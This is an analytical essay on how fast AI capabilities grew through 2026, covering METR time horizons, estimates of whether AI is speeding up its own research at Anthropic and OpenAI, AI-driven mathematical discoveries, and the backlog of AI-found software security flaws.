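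Software has no world champion to beat, so METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, timed by how long a human expert needs, that the model completes half the time. To find it, METR gives the model many tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)*

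where *t* is the time the task takes an expert, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* controls how steeply success falls on longer tasks. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *b* is 1, a model with a horizon of four hours has an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a sixteen-hour task.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
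| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The latest figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months.

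If a work week is forty hours, the horizon has grown about 690-fold since GPT-4. The early part of that growth was probably the easiest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, but that above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But the later, harder growth was no slower. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-6 Astra, the horizon grew fortyfold in about eighteen months, or one doubling every three and a half months.

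The exact numbers are not very reliable. For the version it released in January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Just changing the set of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut one GPT-4 model's by 57%. The plausible range for Opus 4.6 was about 5 to 66 hours. Most of the human times in the November update are also estimates.

Even so, the rise has outpaced careful forecasts. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March she had written *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early that year, predicted that growth would start slowing back towards one doubling every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would have risen from Opus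 4.5's level to about 13 hours by September.

A time horizon still doesn't measure where AI falls in the human range. METR timed skilled professionals with about five years' experience who were new to each task, as a freelancer would be. A forty-hour horizon means AI succeeds half the time on jobs that would take such a person a working week. It doesn't show whether AI writes better software than the best programmers, who might do the same job in a day or find a design nobody else would have thought of.

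### Abilities that lag

METR's tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Real work often has neither, and AI does much worse at it. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the research tasks from its staff that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Their 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work is therefore perhaps two or three hours, compared with a week on METR's tests.

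Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the same comparison at an 80% success rate. The horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, while horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. He thinks the gap has been growing. In an addendum, he answers the objection that some of the tasks people give AI may be impossible, which would make real horizons look shorter than they are. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to make a bad idea work. Impossible tasks seem unlikely to account for a gap of more than thirtyfold, though.

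The largest gap may be in judgment. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new tests of AI that METR's researchers could use, and the staff found none of them good enough. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. There were too few of these tasks to measure reliably how fast judgment is improving. Epoch AI had a similar result when it tried six models on its own everyday work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Two of them nevertheless had the highest scores on Epoch's combined index of AI tests.

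Robots have also been slow to get better at controlling their bodies. An AI Impacts page from several years ago placed them in the slow, fumbling part of the human range at some tasks. It cited one expert's estimate that twenty years of work on grasping had covered less than 1% of the distance to human level. Robots may well have improved since then.

A single model's ability can also depend heavily on how people let it work. GPT-6 Astra normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a different set of tasks, estimates that the model's time horizon falls to between 15 and 40 minutes when it has to answer at once. That is low compared with a week, but well ahead of the same researchers' earlier forecast that such horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028.

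### When did AI reach human level?

People give very different dates for human-level AI, but the dates don't really conflict because each relies on a different test. Yudkowsky has suggested that AI arguably reached the bottom of the human range in 2024, with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1. OpenAI's Greg Brockman declared in September 2026 that artificial general intelligence had arrived. Judged by Epoch's everyday work, AI still hadn't reached human level two months later.

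The same course of events can count as a slow or fast takeoff, depending on the date chosen for the arrival of human-level AI. Suppose AI becomes superintelligent in January 2028. If human-level AI arrived with GPT-4o in May 2024, takeoff will have lasted more than three and a half years, which is slow. If it arrived in September 2026, takeoff will have lasted sixteen months, which is fast. If human level means being a competent all-round employee, and AI only reaches that in late December 2027, takeoff will have been sudden.

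Dates for particular kinds of work are therefore more useful for measuring takeoff than a single date for human-level AI. The date when AI can do every part of AI research, including choosing what to work on, matters to the argument that AI will speed up its own development. OpenAI's models couldn't yet do all of this in September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes them as a "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time, while people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The date when AI can run a factory without people matters more to the argument about power, and it could come years before or after the date for AI research.

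Alexander illustrated a sudden takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and, by 1 February, has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started to build a ring around the sun. AI has now helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it took years to get there from roughly a cow's level, and it has not started to build a ring around the sun. Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams thinks Yudkowsky could be right, but also that AI might be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

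### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025, someone wrote on X that Yudkowsky's drawing, with its tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein, had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism". In his defence, he said that he had won a bet on the question against people who expected slower progress, and that crossing the gap had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history.

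Seven per cent of 75 years is a little over five years. That is short compared with the history of AI, but it is much longer than the weeks or hours he had talked about in 2008. The percentage also depends on counting in years. The computing power used to train leading models has grown at least threefold a year. If it had done so throughout, the last five years would account for

*1 − 1/3⁵ = 242/243*

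or more than 99%, of all the training compute ever used. By that measure, nearly the whole journey has taken place inside the human range. Neither measure is obviously the right one, but compute and researchers are what developers pay for, so the low percentage doesn't show that the distance was easy to cover.

Several people defended Yudkowsky on a forum. Some said his drawing was about the huge space above Einstein, so slow progress below Einstein didn't refute it. This is a fair reading of the drawing, but Yudkowsky himself replied that he had been wrong about how long it would take to get from an apparent village idiot to an apparent Einstein. Others thought it was too early to call this a mistake. They argued that the best models could barely reason until late 2024, and that two of them had reached olympiad gold within a year. The events of 2026 have strengthened this defence. AI went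 from GPT-4o to the Riemann hypothesis in thirty months, so anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's starting point can say that AI crossed the human range, at least in mathematics, in about 3% of its history.

Another explanation is that knowledge can partly make up for a lack of intelligence. Language models have read far more than any person, so they may do an expert's work without learning as quickly as one. A person improves much more from a thousand games of chess than a program does. On this view, the gap in intelligence between the village idiot and Einstein could still be tiny, and AI has been slow to cross it because extra knowledge improves performance less than extra intelligence would. A critic answered that developers had hardly tried to make game-playing programs learn from few games, because the programs can easily play millions against themselves. Both could be right, since the programs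 still learn less from each game than people do, even if developers have hardly tried to change that.

The explanation with the clearest prediction was that models learn mostly by imitating human writing, so they rise very quickly to roughly the level of the people who wrote it. After that they should slow down, because the internet has plenty of ordinary writing but very little by geniuses. This pattern would then be a result of training on human writing, and a different kind of AI might still go quickly from the village idiot to Einstein. Another forum member objected that time horizons showed no such slowdown and had, if anything, started to grow faster.

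The results of 2026 count heavily against a general slowdown. The length of checkable software tasks that models could complete doubled roughly twice as fast as it had over the years to 2025, and in mathematics models went from olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis. METR also estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up. A shortage of writing by geniuses didn't prevent these gains, because models can also practise on problems that a computer can mark, without a human solution to copy.

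The imitation theory fits the evidence better in fields where a computer can't check the answers. There are few good examples of how to choose a research direction, and it may take years to find out whether a choice was right. METR found that models still fall short of people in this kind of judgment. Even there, progress has not been slow, since the best model went from clearly below METR's standard to borderline in a year. The theory therefore probably explains why AI entered the human range so quickly, but its prediction of slow progress through the rest of that range probably doesn't hold in every field.

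## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has sped up, but this would support the argument that better AI builds better AI only if the speed-up came from AI's own work. The company could instead have hired more people and bought more chips. The evidence on this comes partly from older records of how research effort turned into better software, and partly from inside the companies that now let AI do some of the research.

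### What past research suggests about r

If AI did all the research, progress would accelerate with returns to research effort (*r*) above 1 and slow down with returns below 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill look at *r* for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean rapid acceleration. But the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so a value well below 1 is quite possible for two of the fields. All three estimates rely on the same method, so they could easily be wrong in the same direction.

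When progress is steady, *r* is just the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose software becomes three times as efficient each year while the number of researchers doubles. Then

*r = ln 3 / ln 2 ≈ 1.6*

The hard part is measuring the effort. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. Chan and colleagues point out that this distorts *r* only if the number of people left out grew at a different rate from the number counted. If it grew faster, the true *r* is lower than the estimate.

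Compute is probably a bigger problem, because it was growing very fast during the years that the estimates cover. In the example above, suppose the compute for experiments grew 3.3-fold a year, about as fast as the world's stock of AI chips. If people and compute matter equally, research effort grew at the average of their two rates:

*(ln 2 + ln 3.3) / 2 ≈ 0.94*

Dividing ln 3 by this gives an *r* of about 1.2 for people and compute together. But if AI takes over research and nobody adds chips, only half of the effort can grow, so the relevant *r* is half that, about 0.6, which implies that progress would slow down. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how much of an apparently high *r* could come from chips.

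Some software improvements also work only with a lot of compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs and fairly small ones in little runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is

*min(A, T) × T*

where *A* is software quality and *T* is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 changes nothing until the developer gets more compute. Reality is less extreme than this, but they cite evidence that software for training has improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at a small one.

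Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools. They also leave out any advantage one brilliant researcher has over many ordinary ones.

The estimated λ is also oddly high, averaging 1.40, when the usual theory allows at most 1. Changing λ to 1 and leaving β at 1.01 lowers *r* from 1.39 to 0.99, and the acceleration disappears.

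Lowering λ alone isn't quite the right correction, though, because steady progress determines the ratio of λ to β much better than it determines either number. A lower λ would need a lower β to fit the same history. With λ at 1 and β at 0.72, *r* is still 1.39, but progress would accelerate more gently, taking about 23 months instead of 17 to become ten times as fast. The bigger worry is what may have made λ so high. If researchers look impossibly productive because their compute was growing too, then *r* itself is too high, and adjusting β won't correct it.

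### Whether experiments have to grow

How much this matters depends on whether researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. Whitfill and Wu tried to infer this from companies' spending. If compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily swap one for the other should buy much more compute per employee. Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they measured how strongly compute per employee responded to the relative price. The strength of that response, σ, indicates how easily one input replaces the other.

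In the basic version of the model, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research staff (σ) is 2.58. This means that when staff become 10% more expensive relative to compute, compute per employee rises by about 28%, which makes the two strong substitutes. If so, AI could supply most of what research needs even with a fixed number of chips.

Their other version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's leading models, so it counts how many such experiments the company could afford. The estimate of σ then drops to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

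The results differ because each calculation became far cheaper while full-size experiments became more expensive. Leading models grew so quickly that the cost of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. If small experiments are good enough, the companies seem to have been taking advantage of cheaper compute, but if researchers need full-size ones, the companies seem to have been paying more and more for something they couldn't do without.

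The data are too weak to choose between these. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training in every year. This ratio comes from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant over the whole decade, and they admit that this could make their second result badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. The two figures may define research differently. The error would not matter if the ratio were off by the same factor for every company and year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

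OpenAI's recent choices are a small piece of evidence that AI labour can substitute for experiments. Over six months in 2026, the share of its research compute used to run coding AI grew 100-fold. OpenAI could have used that compute for experiments, so it presumably thought the AI's work was worth more. But the share may have started tiny, and a company can sensibly move its first few per cent of compute from experiments to AI labour without wanting to move half of it.

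### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's figure that AI does 26% of its research work with only high-level supervision comes from an index it published in September 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents. It sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 narrow categories at the lowest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude used the findings to grade AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

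At least 90% of the work involved close collaboration with AI or something beyond it, but Claude did none of it with full autonomy.

Since Claude is grading Claude, a consistent bias in its judgment would affect every category. The rise from 1% in March is so large that a moderate bias probably can't explain it, but the exact level is much less certain. Even a perfectly accurate share wouldn't measure speed. If the 26% took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would go

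*1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35*

times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since AI also helps with most of the remaining work. It could also be smaller, if people now spend the time they save checking what AI did.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads research at Anthropic by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to doing all of it by the end of that year. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI improving AI.) This could happen, but the tasks that AI takes over last will presumably be the hardest, and we can't tell from five months of rapid growth how long those will take.

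Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports OpenAI's estimate that its AI agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI would have four times the research labour of its staff alone. But OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of code and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

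### How much faster people work

One way to estimate the effect of AI's work, rather than its amount, is to ask researchers how much more they get done with it. Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity in a survey the company published with its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Technical workers in a METR survey published the following month put their gain at 1.4 to 2 times.

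People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source programmers could use AI on. The programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Someone who sees AI produce a page of code in seconds may overlook the time they then spend correcting it.

That trial used the AI of early 2025, which is now a poor guide to what AI can do. METR already mentioned new data on how AI "accelerates software developers" in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Trials like this also get harder to run as AI improves, since they need programmers who are willing to do half of their tasks without it. The trial remains useful as a reason to doubt surveys. When Anthropic used a survey in a report on the risks of its models, METR (2026) replied that the survey provided little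 evidence, citing its small sample, its coarse and slanted questions, and METR's own earlier research on how poorly people answer such questions.

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day into the company's shared software in mid-2026 as in 2024. The code is worth less than eight times as much, though probably still a lot more, because an engineer who can get a program with a few minutes' effort will ask for many that she wouldn't have spent a day writing. In METR's *Notes*, a collection of shorter research, Thomas Kwa argues from this figure that individual researchers are more than twice as productive under standard economic assumptions.

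Overall progress speeds up by less than staff productivity does. Anthropic estimated that AI would have to raise its staff's productivity roughly fortyfold, about ten times the gain so far, before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this very hard to believe and offers a guess of about fivefold instead. It puts the figure from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model at around eightfold.

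The gap between these guesses is large. If overall progress rises as a fixed power of the speed at which people work, a fourfold gain for the staff would mean the following:

| Staff speed-up needed to double progress | Overall speed-up from a fourfold gain |
|---|---|
| 5 times (Redwood Research) | 1.8 times |
| 8 times (AI Futures Project's model) | 1.6 times |
| 40 times (Anthropic) | 1.3 times |

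So even if everyone agreed that the staff were four times as productive, they could still disagree about whether AI research was moving a third faster or nearly twice as fast.

### The pace of progress

Measuring progress directly avoids these conversions. The usual measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizons also began growing faster that year, by about 40%.

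AI progress almost doubled in speed in early 2024, but AI was not yet doing much AI research, so it can hardly have caused the change. Epoch AI notes that the speedup came at about the time developers began to build models that reason at length before answering, and to train them much more by trial and error. Progress can evidently speed up that much without AI helping to improve itself. Burtsev (2026) argues in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI improvements are feeding on themselves. A company that triples its spending can move very fast even if this feedback loop is weak, and a loop that has just become strong enough to sustain itself may at first look like ordinary growth.

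METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best attempt to separate the causes. METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, and examined internal records of test scores, compute, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

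METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025, so the speed-up it found is in addition to the one in April 2024. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before and wrote that it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

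Including models from every developer lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because its models are less finely tuned to the tests than its rivals' are, so their scores track real progress differently.

The answer also depends on when the faster pace began. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay about the release of Mythos Preview, compares two trend lines that Anthropic drew in April. If the faster pace began with Claude Opus 4.5, the yearly rise in scores went from 15.5 points to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. If it began with the next model, Opus 4.6, the yearly rise went from 15.7 points to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The second line depends heavily on a single very good model. Mythos Preview may also have been unusually large, in which case part of the jump came from compute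 and might not be repeated. METR's estimate is more reliable because it includes another half a year of models.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of a rise in pace from 1 to 1.9. That would be 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the change isn't explained by faster growth in training compute, which is the most obvious alternative. But METR also thinks that other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

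Anthropic said it removed evidence from METR's report because the details could help its competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence could be read in more than one way. Mowshowitz says that the scores of public models alone can still be read as one jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace, and that including unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

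Even so, there is some reason to trust the result. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and one well-known forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's estimate had been only slightly lower than METR's. In August it published a document saying that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

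I think there is fairly strong evidence that AI is now speeding up AI research, at least at Anthropic, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

### Whether the loop could sustain itself

For the acceleration to sustain itself, each improvement in AI has to add enough research to produce another improvement at least as large. Cunningham and colleagues turned this into a test in September 2026. They multiply three numbers:

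*return to research × extra research per index point × index points per unit of software progress*

If the product is above 1, AI progress keeps speeding up even with no more people or chips.

The return to research is the same ratio of growth rates that gives *r*, except that research effort here includes compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software becomes three times as efficient each year and that research effort also triples, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. For the last number, they use Epoch's data on how scores rise with compute. Making software 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index, so doubling its efficiency adds about 4.5. The extra research that each point has to bring is then

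*1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15*

or 15%. As an example, they note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would pass the test if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

Tracing one improvement through the feedback loop shows why this is the dividing line. Making software 10% more efficient adds about 0.6 points to the index. If each point brings 15% more research, total research rises by roughly 10%, which is enough to make software another 10% more efficient. If each point brings only 9% more, the next improvement is under 6%, the one after that is about 3%, and all the improvements, including the first, add up to about 23%.

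The 9% is their estimate of where things stood. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points. At the start of that period, studies didn't clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. By the end, Anthropic's staff were reporting the fourfold gain. Spread evenly over 16 points, this is

*4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09*

or 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. It also describes only the staff, who are just one of the things that research needs. Other figures for the gain would give these results:

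| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times (low end of METR's survey) | 2% |
| 2 times (high end of METR's survey) | 4% |
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff) | 9% |
| 9.4 times | 15%, the threshold |

With a gain of 1.4 times, the loop would be too weak by a factor of about seven, within Naam's estimated range of 5 to 10. With Anthropic's figure, it would be too weak by a factor of less than two. Much of the disagreement about how close the threshold is therefore comes from differences in how much people trust self-reported productivity.

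An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Suppose productivity doubled over the first twelve points and doubled again over the last four. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but the gain over the last four would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Nobody has measured the gain over such short stretches, but Cunningham and colleagues think it has been increasing, and they don't rule out that it will pass 15% soon.

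The threshold itself is no more certain than the 9%. One estimate that they list has software improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. On the other hand, research effort has probably grown faster since companies began to use AI for so much coding. Changing these assumptions moves the threshold a long way:

| Software improvement per year | Growth in research effort per year | Gain needed per point |
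|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 23% |

In the second row, a true gain of 9% would be enough. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the loop is still below the threshold, though it is useful for identifying what one would need to know.

METR's finding that the pace doubled is compatible with a loop that can't yet sustain itself, because Anthropic keeps adding people and chips, and even a weak loop magnifies what they achieve. At 9% a point, each improvement leads to another about 57% as large, and the series adds up to 2.3 times the original improvement. A loop of that strength could eventually more than double the pace of progress, which would then level off. The loop would die away if the company stopped adding people and chips.

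Looking at one company may miss part of the loop, because Burtsev shows that several companies together can pass the threshold when none would alone. Suppose there are two companies, and each improvement at one leads to another 0.7 times as large there and one 0.4 times as large at the other, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Neither company can keep the process going by itself. But if both improve together, each gets 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from the other's, for a total of 1.1, so progress accelerates at both. Companies that keep more of their research secret, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence, would weaken this effect.

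### Better at what?

Nearly all of these measurements concern work with clear answers. METR explicitly limits its conclusion about Anthropic to well-specified tasks, and the Epoch index uses tests that can be marked. A faster rise in the index could mean that AI is improving faster at everything, or that AI has become very good at helping to build AI that does well on tests like these.

The top-scoring models did not meet Epoch AI's standard on its own everyday work, which gives some support to the narrower reading. But this is little evidence of how fast they were improving at such work, and they could be catching up quickly.

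Cunningham and colleagues expect easily checked work to accelerate first, but some of that work has limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already runs at 50% of the hardware's theoretical speed can be made at most twice as fast on that hardware.

Whether faster software progress extends to broad abilities depends on how much each improvement adds to them. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency adds 10 points to a model's skill at management and the next adds 5, with each later gain half the last. Even if the doublings keep speeding up, the model's skill will never rise by more than 20 points. A lack of data could cause gains to shrink like this. AI can practise programming millions of times in a day, but it can't start a million companies to see which ones fail. Chan and colleagues give biology as another field where AI might have to learn from slow and expensive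 feedback.

But narrow research might overcome this limit. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI working only to raise test scores could discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples, or keep learning while people use them. A model like that could learn management roughly as a person does, from a few years of experience.

Research includes both kinds of work, so its less checkable parts are a useful place to look for early signs. In April 2026, Anthropic compared AI with its researchers at deciding what to do next in a project. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This is progress in judgment, but choosing the next step in a project someone else designed is much easier than deciding which project is worth a year of work.

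## What gains in machine intelligence have changed in the world

If AI speeds up its own development, it will become more intelligent. Whether it also becomes more powerful depends on what intelligence can change outside the AI companies, and AI is now good enough in several fields for people to check this. Mathematics should show the largest effect, because a proof only has to be thought of and checked, while most other work also needs materials, permission or other people's cooperation.

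### Discoveries in mathematics and algorithms

In August 2026, METR collected public records of discoveries to see whether the pace had changed around the start of the year. Its *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports a sharp acceleration in finding security flaws, a likely one in mathematics, and no clear one in algorithms.

The evidence from mathematics was still limited. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but the number of discoveries may not have risen as much. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) had examined recent papers and found no more theorems, figures or tables per paper than before. On five well-known lists of open problems, METR found only three problems that AI had helped to solve that year.

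By December this picture was badly out of date. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four. Counterexamples can be easier to find than proofs, but they made up only a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

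The results were also cheap. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them in October, with full solutions to 63% of those. It estimates that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the total is between $1,100 and $11,000 per result, at most about a month's pay for a well-paid mathematician.

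These results haven't changed much outside mathematics yet. In October, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of them. He has no doubt that some would follow if mathematicians understood the new ideas and put them to other uses. So even in the field that depends most on thought, practical effects may depend on people reading several hundred difficult papers. AI could presumably read the papers and apply the ideas faster, but Aaronson would rather keep human understanding central.

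METR tracked progress on seven algorithmic problems and found no clear change of pace in any of them. This is surprising, because algorithms are about as easy to check as proofs, and a better one can be useful the same day. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has gained around 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013, and AI has contributed none of them. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI has made five contributions, which account for a fairly small share of the progress.

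METR found this puzzling. People may have spent far less on using AI for these problems than for finding security flaws. AI companies may also be making such discoveries and keeping them secret, which would fit METR's later estimate that AI had sped up research at Anthropic. Even a good algorithm can have a small effect. In 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its AI had made an important calculation in the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The calculation must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time, because running it 1.23 times as fast shortens it by about 19%.

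### Finding flaws and fixing them

Security flaws are mistakes in software that an attacker can use to break in. Finding one takes mostly thought, and the number that people and AI find has jumped. METR's figures include curl, a tool for transferring data, and OpenSSL, which encrypts a lot of internet traffic:

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Pace compared with 2025 |
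|---|---|---|---|
| curl | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

AI accounts for much of the rise in the first two rows. Only 1.3% of Microsoft's flaws show any sign that AI found them, but finders don't always say how they found a flaw. Some of the rise could also come from people searching harder because they are worried about AI.

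Fixing the flaws has gone much more slowly. The best public figures come from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners use the company's models to search important software. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for open-source software as of 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
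| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by them | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

More than half of the reports went straight to maintainers without the outside review, so not every row is a subset of the one above it. The drop at the end is real, though, since maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

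Critics use a lower number. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 fixes and another 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while 629 also includes flaws that maintainers fixed but the ledger does not mark as fixed. It adds that VulnCheck sells data on security flaws, and that outsiders cannot count the flaws that partners such as Microsoft quietly fix in their own products. The backlog is growing whichever number is better. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the ledger gained 15 fixes between early September and early November, while Claude found 11,813 more possible flaws.

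Somebody has to check the vulnerabilities that AI finds in software. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to do this. Its new service lets maintainers receive findings before Anthropic has checked them, which leaves the checking to the maintainers. The maintainer of curl reviewed 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 did not describe security flaws.

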